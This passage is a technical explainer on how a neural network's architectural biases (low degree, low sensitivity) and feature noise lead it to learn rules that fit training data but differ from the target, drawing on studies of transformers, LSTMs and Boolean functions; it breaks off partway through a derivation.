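# How a neural network's architecture can lead it to learn the wrong rule

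## What an architecture's bias is, and how it can produce a wrong rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The architecture, which training does not change, specifies how many layers there are, which units feed into which, and which weights must be equal. Two networks with different architectures can match every label on the same examples and still give different answers on a new input.

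The target rule is the function that produced the labels from the clean inputs. A wrong rule is a learned function that does well on the training distribution (the kind of inputs the examples came from) but differs from the target rule on other inputs.

### Why examples never settle the rule

Suppose we have three examples of a function from two bits to one: 00 has the label 0, while 01 and 10 have the label 1. Of the sixteen possible functions, only two fit all three examples: OR (at least one bit is 1) and XOR (exactly one bit is 1). They give different outputs for 11, and the examples don't determine which output is correct.

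More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ten bits give 1,024 possible inputs. After 1,000 different correct examples, 24 inputs are still unseen, so 2²⁴ functions (nearly 17 million) fit all the examples. For each unseen input, exactly half of those functions output 1.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner needs a bias to generalize beyond its training examples. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with those examples. A learner without one can only repeat the labels it has stored. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, quotes this definition and connects Mitchell's argument with David Hume's problem of induction. This is now usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner end up with one rule when several fit the data.

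Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias. It doesn't show that any given bias is good. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that among the rules consistent with the examples there is always one that gets every new case wrong, and a learner biased towards that one would do worse than a learner that declined to answer. (The no-free-lunch theorem makes a related point: averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats any other on unseen inputs.)

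### Hard constraints and soft preferences

An architecture can carry a bias in two ways. The first is a hard constraint, a property that every function the network can compute must have. The standard example is the convolutional network, mostly used for images. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one with most of the connections removed and the rest forced to share weights, so that one small filter slides over the whole picture. When the picture shifts, the filter's responses shift with it, whatever weights the network learns.

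A soft preference leaves the other functions available and makes training tend away from them. Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted by minimising

loss = (misfit to the data) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty grows with the power. If the points lie on a straight line, a great many settings of the coefficients pass through all of them, and the straight line costs the least. If the points lie on a curve, the higher terms come into use, because the misfit now costs more than the penalty.

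The same constraint can often be imposed as either a hard restriction or a soft bias. For example, one could softly impose a convolutional network's constraints on a fully connected network by penalising every weight that the convolutional network lacks and every difference between weights that it would share. Wilson reports work by Finzi and colleagues in which a soft bias towards rotational symmetry did as well on molecules as a network with the symmetry built in. He concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also recommends soft biases over hard restrictions.

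*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that Rawski and Heinz object to this distinction because every learner can compute only a fixed class of functions, and so works under a hard constraint. That is true, but the paper replies that in large networks, preferences among the functions in that class do more to determine what the network learns than the limits of the class do. Both the limits and the preferences can lead to a wrong rule, and they need different remedies, which seems reason enough to distinguish them.

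### Representable, learnable, learned

An architecture can create a soft preference without an explicit penalty, because training reaches some functions more easily than others. We therefore need to distinguish three terms. A rule is *representable* if some setting of the weights computes it, *learnable* if training finds such weights under some available choice of data, loss or training settings, and *learned* if this network ended up with it on this run.

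An architecture may be able to compute a function that training does not find. One example is the parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes all positions of a sequence together and weighs them against one another. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reviews earlier work by Chiang and Cholak, who showed that a transformer can compute parity but found that ordinary training does not reach that solution. Hahn and Rofin explain this geometrically. On long inputs, the weights that compute parity sit at isolated points, so a slight change to them makes the network compute a quite different function, usually one that depends much less on each single bit.

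Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give an example small enough to examine in detail. Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with exactly three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and all other cells die or stay dead. A convolutional network with 25 weights can compute one step, and Springer and Kenyon wrote down weights that work. One filter adds up the cell and its eight neighbours and subtracts 2. Another adds up the neighbours and a tenth of the cell and subtracts 3. Both turn negative results into zero. The network then subtracts ten times the second result from the first, and the answer is positive exactly when the cell should be alive at the next step.

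They then trained 64 copies of this network from random weights, each on a million random boards. Only three of the 64, about 4.7%, learned the rule, while networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time. Success depended a good deal on luck in the starting weights. When they reversed the sign of one randomly chosen weight in a set of starting weights that had led to success, about 20% of the reruns failed. The choice of boards also mattered. The smallest network's success rate rose to 14% when about 35% of cells were alive at the start, and fell quickly when the proportion was higher or lower.

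These failures are different from learning a wrong rule. The training boards fully determine the correct rule, because a cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have only 512 possible patterns, and a million boards show every pattern many times. Some of the failed networks predicted that every cell would be dead, whatever the board, and their training loss stayed high, so anyone watching it would know that something had gone wrong. A network that has learned a wrong rule has a low training loss, so the loss doesn't reveal the problem.

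### Four properties of rules

These biases mostly concern four properties. A function is *invariant* under a change to its input if the output stays the same. For example, AND gives the same output when you swap its two input bits. A function is *equivariant* if the output changes in a matching way. For example, negating each of two bits turns 01 into 10. If you swap the input bits to get 10, the output bits also swap, giving 01.

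*Sensitivity* measures how much a function of bits reacts to small changes. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as

I[f] = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ),

with x drawn uniformly at random. In words, it is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Degree* is the largest number of input bits multiplied together in any term when the function is written as a polynomial. Four functions of three bits, coded as 0 and 1, show how the properties vary:

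| Function | Polynomial | Sensitivity | Degree | Invariant under reordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are 1 (AND) | x₁x₂x₃ | 0.75 | 3 | yes |
| First bit | x₁ | 1 | 1 | no |
| Majority | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ | 1.5 | 3 | yes |
| Parity (odd number of 1s) | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | yes |

Sensitivity and degree can rank the same function differently, although people often describe both low sensitivity and low degree as "simplicity". AND has the lowest sensitivity of the four functions in the table but ties with parity for the highest degree. The two measures are related because, as Hahn and Rofin note, any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. Degree is the size of the largest subset with nonzero weight, whereas sensitivity depends on how much weight the large subsets carry.

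### Three routes to a wrong rule

The most direct way an architecture can produce a wrong rule is by excluding the right one, so that no setting of the weights computes the target. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) described this problem in the symbolic programs of the time, which could not learn a concept that their fixed language could not describe. For a neural network example, suppose the architecture adds up its input bits before doing anything else, and the target is the first bit. The network must give 01 and 10 the same output, so it gets at least one of them wrong, however much data it sees. But if the training set contains only 00 and 11, the network scores perfectly on it, and the score doesn't reveal the error. A network has the same problem whenever it has a built-in symmetry that its task lacks.

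An architecture can lead a network to the wrong rule even if the network can represent the right one. In the examples above, a fully connected network can represent both OR and XOR, and both fit the data. Which one it learns depends on its soft preferences. If training tends towards low sensitivity, the network will learn OR, which has a sensitivity of 1, rather than XOR, which has a sensitivity of 2. OR is the right rule only if the labels came from it.

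The remaining route is noise, and its effect depends on whether the errors are in the labels or the inputs. *Label noise* is random error in the labels only. For AND, it could change the record "11, label 1" to "11, label 0". *Feature noise* is random error in the inputs only, which could change the same record to "10, label 1". If label noise flips fewer than half the labels at random, the target is still the rule with the fewest expected errors, because the correct label remains the more common one at every input. With feature noise, the target may not be the rule with the fewest expected errors.

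Suppose a network is trained to compute the AND of two bits, all four inputs are equally likely, and each bit flips independently with probability p before the network sees it. A network that applies AND to the noisy bits errs with probability ½ − ½(1 − p)², while one that always answers 0 errs 25% of the time. At p = 0.1, AND errs only 9.5% of the time, but above p ≈ 0.29 it does worse than the constant, and at p = 0.35 it errs 29% of the time. The constant is then the *best predictor on noisy inputs*, meaning the function of the noisy inputs that makes the fewest errors. Training that perfectly minimizes errors will therefore find the constant, even though the target is AND. In other cases, the noise gives the target and a simpler function nearly the same error rate, and the architecture's preference decides which one the network learns.

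### How to expose a wrong rule

The usual check in machine learning, holding back some of the data and testing on it, doesn't catch any of these errors. If 11 never appears in training, it never appears in held-out data from the same source either. With feature noise at p = 0.35, the check even favors the wrong rule, ranking the constant above AND.

We can tell which rule a network has learned by writing down the candidate rules and testing it on inputs where they disagree. For OR and XOR, the only such input is 11, and for feature noise, the inputs to test are the clean ones. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy inputs labelled by randomly drawn functions of a few bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy held-out data, and only tests on clean inputs showed that most had not learned the target function.

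The test can only compare rules that someone has thought of. If the network gives a wrong answer on an input where the candidate rules disagree, it has not learned the target rule. Showing that it has learned a particular other rule requires its answers to match that rule on many such inputs, and even then they could also match a third rule that nobody listed. Random-looking errors on strange inputs may only mean that the network breaks down on those inputs.

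### Is it the architecture?

When a network learns a wrong rule, the architecture may be the cause, but the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the initial weights and the data also influence the result. A researcher can control for these by holding them fixed, changing the architecture and repeating the experiment over many random starts. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead tried to give different architectures the same bias.

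They used meta-learning, in which an outer round of training over many small tasks tunes a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task of the same kind in a single step. They trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each item to the next. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 200 steps.

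On the easiest task, learning a logical concept over four features, the differences between architectures nearly vanished. With five examples, accuracy from random starts ran from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on whether the inputs came as images or as bits. After meta-learning the range was 82.3% to 85.8%. Recognising handwritten characters, with twenty characters to tell apart and five examples of each, gave a less tidy result:

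| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-training the initial weights cut a transformer's gap behind the convolutional network from 62 points to about 5, but the gap was 34 points when the meta-training alphabets were less varied. The LSTM never caught up. So initial weights can provide much of the bias that an architecture otherwise would, provided the new tasks resemble those used in meta-training.

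A bias instilled by meta-training can do harm when the new tasks differ from the meta-training tasks. In one experiment, Bencomo and colleagues had networks infer a remainder function (x mod m) from noisy samples. They meta-trained the networks on values of m up to 20 and tested them on 21 to 40, and every architecture failed badly. When given a sample for every integer in the range, each meta-trained architecture had a larger error after one step of training than the same architecture had after one step from random weights. One LSTM they plotted kept producing curves like those from meta-training, although its examples fit a different function.

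Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. Their design supports a slightly narrower claim, because their method also learns a step size and direction for each weight, so the results can't be attributed to initial weights alone. They also compared accuracy, which two networks can share while following different rules. Still, the result shows that a bias is not a property of the architecture alone. For example, "Transformers favour low-sensitivity functions" is a claim about transformers that start from ordinary random weights and train with a standard optimiser, and a different start could make it false.

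## Incomplete training inputs: networks that choose the lowest-degree rule

In the example of OR and XOR, the training set lacked one of the four inputs, and the network's answer there depended on its bias. The same happens on a larger scale whenever a whole class of inputs is missing from training. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) mention a network that learns a voting rule from a polarized group of voters and then has to apply it to an unpolarized one. They found that, for several kinds of network, training on such incomplete data ends at or near the lowest-degree function that fits the examples. If the target function has a higher degree, the network has learned the wrong rule.

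### Boolean functions as polynomials

The result is easiest to follow with bits written as +1 (yes) and −1 (no) instead of 1 and 0. This doesn't change a function's degree, and it lets us write parity as a product of bits. The product x₁x₂ is +1 when the two bits agree and −1 when they differ, and a product of any number of bits is +1 when an even number of them are −1.

Every function of ±1 bits is a sum of such products, each with its own coefficient, and there is only one way to write it. To find the coefficient of a product, multiply the function by that product and average over all inputs. For example, multiplying "x₁ or x₂" by x₁x₂ gives +1 on one input and −1 on the other three, so the coefficient of x₁x₂ is −½. The functions we need are:

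- x₁ or x₂ = ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)
- x₁ and x₂ = ½(−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)
- majority of three = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

For a function with outputs ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can measure what share of this total weight is at each degree. Majority has ¾ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3. Abbe and colleagues call the list of these shares, from the highest degree down, the degree profile. The lowest-degree fit is the function that fits the training data with the least weight at the highest degree. Ties are broken by the weight at the next degree down, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

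### Two gaps and the rules they produce

Suppose the target is x₁x₂, and x₂ is +1 in every training example. The labels then equal x₁. Every function of the form

(1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂

fits perfectly, whatever the value of a, because x₁ and x₁x₂ are equal when x₂ = +1. The lowest-degree fit has a = 0, which leaves x₁. But when x₂ = −1 the target is −x₁, so a network that has learned x₁ is wrong on every unseen input. Tossing a coin would do better.

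Another example is the majority of three voters, where the third votes yes in every training example. Substituting x₃ = +1 into the majority polynomial gives ½(1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂), which is "x₁ or x₂", because only one more yes is needed. This is also the lowest-degree fit, since including x₃ in any term would raise that term's degree. When the third voter votes no, both of the others must vote yes, so the target becomes "x₁ and x₂". The learned rule is therefore wrong whenever the first two voters disagree, which is half of the unseen inputs.

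The learned function can take values other than ±1 outside the training data. In one of Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the target was again x₁x₂, but the training data left out the inputs where both bits are −1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches the target on all the training data but gives −3 on the missing inputs, where the target is +1.

### What is proved

The main proof is for the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. The proof assumes that the number of hidden units grows without limit and that the target and the gap involve only a few of the d input bits.

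A random hidden unit responds weakly to products of many bits. Its squared coefficient on a product of k bits shrinks like 1/dᵏ, so giving such a product the coefficient c requires output weights with a total squared size of about c²dᵏ. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, ends at the fitting function with the smallest output weights if it starts from zero. For the x₁x₂ example, leaving out constant factors, training therefore minimises

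(1 − a)²d + a²d²,

which is smallest at a = 1/(d + 1). With 15 input bits, a is about 0.06, and it approaches zero as irrelevant bits are added. Abbe and colleagues call a the leakage, the share of the higher-degree rule that survives.

This proof also needs a suitable activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. ReLU, the common choice that turns negative values into zero, doesn't fully qualify. Abbe and colleagues trained random features models on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ fixed at +1. With a polynomial activation, the model dropped x₀ from both terms. With ReLU, it dropped x₀ from the shorter term but divided the longer one equally between x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. (Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed such preferences by learning new activation functions.)

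Abbe and colleagues also have proofs for two kinds of linear network. These networks can compute only weighted sums of the input bits, so they can't represent x₁x₂. The proofs cover a narrower choice, which is whether the network gives a weight to a bit that never changes in training or adds a constant to the output. With small enough starting weights, it adds the constant. The constant in the output layer changes quickly from the start, whereas updates to the other weights are proportional to weights that are still tiny. By the time the weight on the unchanging bit could grow, there is little error left for it to correct.

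*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the theory to non-Boolean functions. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if all bits after the first N₀ stay at +1 in training, the lowest-degree fit uses only the first N₀ bits, so it is wrong for every target that depends on a later bit.

### What is only observed, and where it fails

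There is no such proof for transformers. The evidence comes from experiments, mostly with encoder-only transformers, whose positions can all use information from one another. Abbe and colleagues trained these on all the 15-bit inputs outside the gap, with ten runs for each of three target functions, and then computed the coefficients of the learned functions. For all three targets, the learned functions were very close to the lowest-degree fit.

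In other set-ups, networks favored the lowest-degree rule less strongly. A fully connected network with four hidden layers leaked noticeably, and large learning rates increased the leakage. A transformer almost recovered the true function when the target was the product of four bits, one of them frozen at +1, and the input contained no other bits. Adding a few irrelevant bits restored the lowest-degree rule.

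The strangest exceptions came from transformers with a causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions, as in language models that generate text. Abbe and colleagues removed the position codes, which mark where each bit is, and trained the networks on products of two bits out of 16. When the target was the product of the first two bits, freezing the first gave a leakage of 0.55, while freezing the second gave −0.02. When the target was the product of the last two bits, freezing the final one gave 0.47. Restoring the position codes reduced the largest leakage to 0.17.

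Leakage of this size can change the sign of the network's output. On the unseen inputs, the function (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂ equals (1 − 2a)x₁, while the target is −x₁, so the sign is right only if a is above ½. It is therefore right at a = 0.55 and wrong at a = 0.47, though the output is close to zero in both cases. The claim that transformers learn the lowest-degree rule holds well for encoders when most of the input bits are irrelevant, but much less reliably elsewhere.

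### Transformers, LSTMs and sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured sensitivity rather than degree. Sensitivity is how often flipping one input bit changes a function's output, which is about half the time for a random Boolean function. The paper first compared untrained transformers with untrained LSTMs. When the weights were drawn from a wide range, the transformers computed functions far less sensitive than random ones, and far less sensitive than those the LSTMs computed. With the usual starting weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

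The difference persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fit every label. There are about a trillion such strings, so a trained network's sensitivity mostly reflects its outputs on strings it never saw. The transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions.

Whether that helps depends on the target. When the label was the parity of four of the 40 input bits, transformers generalised well from 30,000 examples, while LSTMs fit all the training examples but scored close to chance on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs succeeded and transformers did poorly. On the four-bit task, transformers also tolerated 5% to 20% wrong labels, but Peters and colleagues found that this tolerance did not extend to randomly flipped input bits.

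Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that low sensitivity explains the transformers' success on sparse parities. On two datasets of movie reviews, trained transformers didn't consistently have lower sensitivity, and on some tasks with strings of varying length the two architectures performed about equally.

### Why high sensitivity is hard to reach

Hahn and Rofin offered an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the weights. It starts from attention, which combines information from different positions by averaging. In a string of n bits, flipping one bit changes the average by an amount of order 1/n. If the network did nothing but average, no single bit of a long input could have much effect on the output.

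Layer normalization can undo this. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the activations are almost equal, the standard deviation is tiny, so the division greatly magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that a sensitive function needs either large weights or large magnification, and that for parity this requirement grows roughly as √n, where n is the length of the input. For majority and "first bit", their bound doesn't require the average magnification to grow.

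Large magnification is fragile because it depends on activations that nearly cancel. A tiny random change to the weights usually spoils the cancellation and lowers the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a function with average sensitivity s, and the input length n is large, then an arbitrarily small random change to the weights alters the outputs by a mean squared amount of at least about s/n. For parity, s = n, so the bound is about 1, which is the loss of a network that always outputs 0. The weights that compute parity therefore sit at isolated points, each at a very narrow minimum of the loss.

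The last step in the argument is that gradient-based training tends to find wide, flat minima rather than narrow ones. Hahn and Rofin take this claim from other work and say that their theorems are about the loss landscape, not the training process.

They tested the prediction on incomplete data. They labelled some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings with a random function, trained a transformer on those, and used it to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. They then trained new transformers on the full table of each function, and the ones that fit the completed functions reached flatter minima than the ones that fit the originals.

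A function's average sensitivity is the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by the degree of its term, so Hahn and Rofin present their theory as an explanation of the low-degree results too, but it explains them only in part. The average sensitivity of (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂ is (1 − a)² + 2a², which is smallest at a = ⅓, yet Abbe and colleagues found negligible leakage in encoder transformers on this kind of task. In the voting example, the least sensitive yes-or-no rule that fits is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", with sensitivity 0.75 against 1 for "x₁ or x₂". That rule has degree 3 and would be wrong on three quarters of the unseen inputs instead of half.

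### Later confirmation and correction

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the link between sensitivity and sharp minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity also accompanies flatter minima and greater robustness for non-Boolean functions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that higher-degree functions need larger weights and produce a more sharply curved loss, because part of the network must approximate an oscillating function.

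Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, make a more substantial correction. They argue that average sensitivity hides an important quantity, the number of inputs with zero sensitivity, on which no single flip changes the output. The paper proves that a transformer with randomly drawn weights, if it is wide enough for its depth, almost surely has such inputs at every sufficiently long length, and that their number grows with length. Majority has a great many such inputs, but parity has none. "First bit" also has none, even though its average sensitivity is only 1, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer.

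The number of insensitive functions doesn't fully explain this. A Boolean function picked at random has about a 63% probability of having at least one zero-sensitivity input, compared with a probability of 1 for random transformers on long inputs.

Kövér and colleagues call functions without such inputs provably unlearnable, which seems too strong. Their theorem applies to randomly drawn weights in the limit of very long inputs, and their own transformers reliably learned "first bit" at moderate lengths. The correction does show that low average sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a transformer can keep computing a rule as inputs get longer.

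### Could any learner have known better?

Arguably, the fault lies in the data rather than the architecture, since a learner that chose x₁x₂ would be wrong whenever the labels came from x₁. Abbe and colleagues accept this, writing that on unseen inputs "all bets are off". The argument seems right for a frozen bit, where most people would also guess x₁.

The gap in the data makes errors possible, but the architecture influences which errors occur. Random guesses would be right on half of the unseen inputs, while the lowest-degree rule is right on none of them. Architectures with different biases also gave different answers after training on the same inputs.

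The objection is also weaker when the examples contain a pattern that suggests the right answer. One of Abbe and colleagues' targets was a sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring bits on a circle: x₀x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁₄x₀x₁. Training left out the inputs with x₀, x₁ and x₂ all at −1. Someone who had worked out the other 14 products would surely guess the remaining one. The transformer instead replaced x₀x₁x₂ with a sum of lower-degree terms. On the missing inputs, this replacement equals 7 and the product equals −1, so the squared error is 64. Those inputs make up an eighth of the total, so the expected squared error over all inputs is 8. The measured error was 8.14.

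Adding a penalty for outputs that change when the bits are reordered cut the error to 0.95. This was a single, preliminary demonstration, and it was slightly odd because the penalty covered all reorderings, even though most of them change the target. It also required knowing that symmetry was relevant.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include the missing inputs in training, and which ones you include can matter more than how many. Abbe and colleagues proved that exactly one function of degree r or less matches a given target on all inputs with at most r bits at −1. If the target has degree r or less, that function is the target, so the preference for low degree leads to the right rule. With 15 bits and a target of degree 3, this takes only 576 of the 32,768 possible inputs, whereas training on all 16,384 inputs that remain when one bit is frozen may not be enough.

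If r is smaller than the target's degree, the same theorem explains why networks often fail on problems longer than those they were trained on, if we treat the number of −1s as the length. For example, when the target is the product of three bits and the training inputs have at most one −1, the lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. On inputs with two −1s, it gives −3 instead of +1.

Changing the order of the training inputs can also help. Abbe and colleagues first trained a fully connected network on inputs with few −1s, then added inputs with more −1s each time the loss became small. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, while the same network trained in the ordinary order failed even with 100,000 examples. The method speeds up the learning of high-degree rules, but it can't make up for inputs missing from the training set, because even its final stage uses only that set.

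For highly sensitive targets, another option is to split the computation into steps. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. The minima stayed flat even for strings of around 300 bits.

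## Randomly flipped inputs: transformers that settle on a simpler function

The wrong rules in the previous section came from inputs that were missing in training, but feature noise can lead a network to learn a wrong rule even when no input is missing. Peters and colleagues studied this with strings of bits. For each example, they drew a clean string x at random, computed its label f(x), and flipped each bit of x independently with probability p. They trained the network on only the noisy string z and the correct label f(x). They then tested it on clean strings, where a network that had learned f would make no mistakes.

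They had in mind tasks such as decoding messages sent over an unreliable channel, and language models that learn arithmetic from text containing mistakes. Their experiments use only bits, so the best possible answer to every noisy string can be calculated.

### The best predictor on noisy inputs

Many clean strings could have turned into the same noisy string z, so the best predictor outputs the label that is more probable given z. With labels written as +1 and −1, it is

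f*(z) = sign( E[ f(x) | z ] ),

which is the sign of the target averaged over the noise.

Take the AND of three bits. If the network sees 111, the label is 1 only if no bit flipped, which has probability (1 − p)³. If it sees 110, the label is 1 only if the last bit flipped and the other two did not. The other cases work the same way:

| 1s in the noisy string | Probability that the label is 1 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.25 |
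|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1 − p)³ | 72.9% | 42.2% |
| 2 | (1 − p)²p | 8.1% | 14.1% |
| 1 | (1 − p)p² | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| 0 | p³ | 0.1% | 1.6% |

At p = 0.1, the best predictor is AND itself, which answers 1 for 111 and 0 for every other string. But (1 − p)³ falls below one half at p ≈ 0.206, and above that rate the best answer is 0 for every string. At p = 0.25, the constant 0 errs on 12.5% of noisy cases, while AND errs on about 14.5%. On clean inputs, AND is always right, while the constant 0 is wrong on 111.

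The polynomials from the previous section show why noise tends to produce simpler predictors. On average, a noisy ±1 bit keeps only 1 − 2p of its value, so averaging over the noise multiplies a product of k bits by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. The AND of three bits is

¼(−3 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃).

At p = 0.25, the single bits shrink to a half, the products of two bits to a quarter and the product of all three to an eighth, while the constant stays at −¾. For 111, the sum is then −0.16 instead of +1, so its sign has changed. (Linear regression has a similar effect, called attenuation, in which noise in an input flattens the fitted slope.)

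### Functions that noise leaves unchanged

In *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018) call a function self-predicting if it is its own best predictor when its input bits are randomly flipped. They show that parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are self-predicting at every noise rate below one half.

For parity, the reason is that the polynomial has only one term, and noise shrinks that term without changing its sign. With four bits and p = 0.1, noise multiplies the term by 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the parity of the noisy bits matches the label only about 70% of the time, but no other function of those bits does better.

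The proof for majority uses symmetry. An extra yes vote never changes the result from yes to no, reversing every vote reverses the result, and the order of the voters doesn't matter. Weinberger and Shayevitz proved that the best predictor has each of these properties if the target does. By May's theorem, a result from voting theory, majority is the only function with all three, so the best predictor must be majority.

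Low sensitivity doesn't make a function self-predicting. AND is much less sensitive than parity, the most sensitive function there is, but AND loses the property at moderate noise while parity keeps it. When p is close to one half, a function can be self-predicting only if it is constant or balanced, meaning that it outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs.

Even a balanced function can have a best predictor that differs from it. Weinberger and Shayevitz describe an "enlightened dictator", a chairperson whose vote decides unless all the other members disagree. This function is balanced, but with a committee of five, its best predictor changes at p ≈ 0.23. Above that rate, if the noisy record shows the chair alone against the other four, then probably the chair did vote that way and at least one of the four agreed. The best predictor therefore ignores the other members and copies the chair's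 recorded vote.

How much noise a function tolerates depends on how many input bits affect its output. If k bits affect it and p is below 1 − 2^(−1/k), a string is more likely than not to have no errors in those bits, so every such function is self-predicting. This limit is 0.29 for two bits, 0.206 for three and 0.083 for eight, and it is about 0.69/k for large k. As p rises, AND and OR stop being self-predicting exactly at the limit, and most other functions stop at slightly higher values. Weinberger and Shayevitz proved that if p = c/k for a fixed c > 1, the fraction of functions that are still self-predicting shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

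They also proved that the target's error on noisy inputs is never more than twice that of the best predictor. A target can therefore stop being the best predictor and still be nearly as good, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the architecture.

### Where transformers succeed

Peters and colleagues compared encoder-only transformers with LSTMs. For each task and noise rate, they trained 300 networks of each type, randomly choosing the starting weights and settings such as depth and learning rate. Except in the parity task, they took the settings from ranges in which at least 70% of the networks had learned the function from clean data. The failures on noisy data therefore don't mean the networks were too small.

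In the majority tasks, three or five of the 20 to 50 input bits were relevant, and the models trained on 2,000 noisy examples. The median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data, which is about 84% for a majority of five at p = 0.1. At modest noise rates, even the best of the 300 LSTMs did worse than the median transformer.

For the parity of four bits out of 20, they used 5,000 training examples and counted the networks that reached 95% accuracy on clean strings. Many transformers and many LSTMs failed. The two succeeded about equally often without noise, but with noise the LSTMs almost never succeeded, while some transformers still did.

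Parity is also a special case because flipping input bits has the same effect as flipping labels at random. The parity of the noisy string differs from the label exactly when an odd number of relevant bits flipped, and because the clean strings are uniformly random, the noisy string contains no information about whether that happened. For four relevant bits at p = 0.1, the equivalent label-flip probability is about 30%. Bhattamishra and colleagues had already found that transformers can learn four-bit parities from partly wrong labels, so learning them from noisy inputs is weak evidence of how transformers handle feature noise in general.

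Peters and colleagues suggest that transformers outperform LSTMs on these tasks because they are biased toward functions with low sensitivity. With noisy inputs, similar strings often have conflicting labels, and a function that fits all of them has to be very sensitive. A network biased against such functions will overfit less. If the best predictor is also the target, as it is for odd majorities and parities, avoiding overfitting is enough to find the right rule.

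Low sensitivity also helps when the training inputs are clean and the test inputs are noisy. If a function has sensitivity I, flipping each input bit with probability p changes its output with probability at most pI. For the AND of three bits at p = 0.1, this bound is 7.5%, and the actual probability is 6.8%. Earlier reports that transformers are robust to noise are about this situation, and they don't imply that a transformer can learn the right rule from noisy training inputs.

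### Where they fail

Peters and colleagues then generated 3,200 random functions on ten-bit inputs. Each function depended on five to eight of the bits (their appendix gives five to seven), and flip rates ranged from 0 to 0.3. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so 5,000 training examples include nearly all of them, and missing inputs are not the problem here.

The transformers from the first section predicted noisy strings almost as well as possible but mostly failed on clean ones. They overfitted little, and learned the target only when it had about the same sensitivity and error on noisy inputs as the best predictor. Below p ≈ 0.1, the two functions were usually identical.

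To find out how much simpler the best predictor usually is, Peters and colleagues calculated its average sensitivity when the target is a random function of n bits. For large n, it is approximately

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ).

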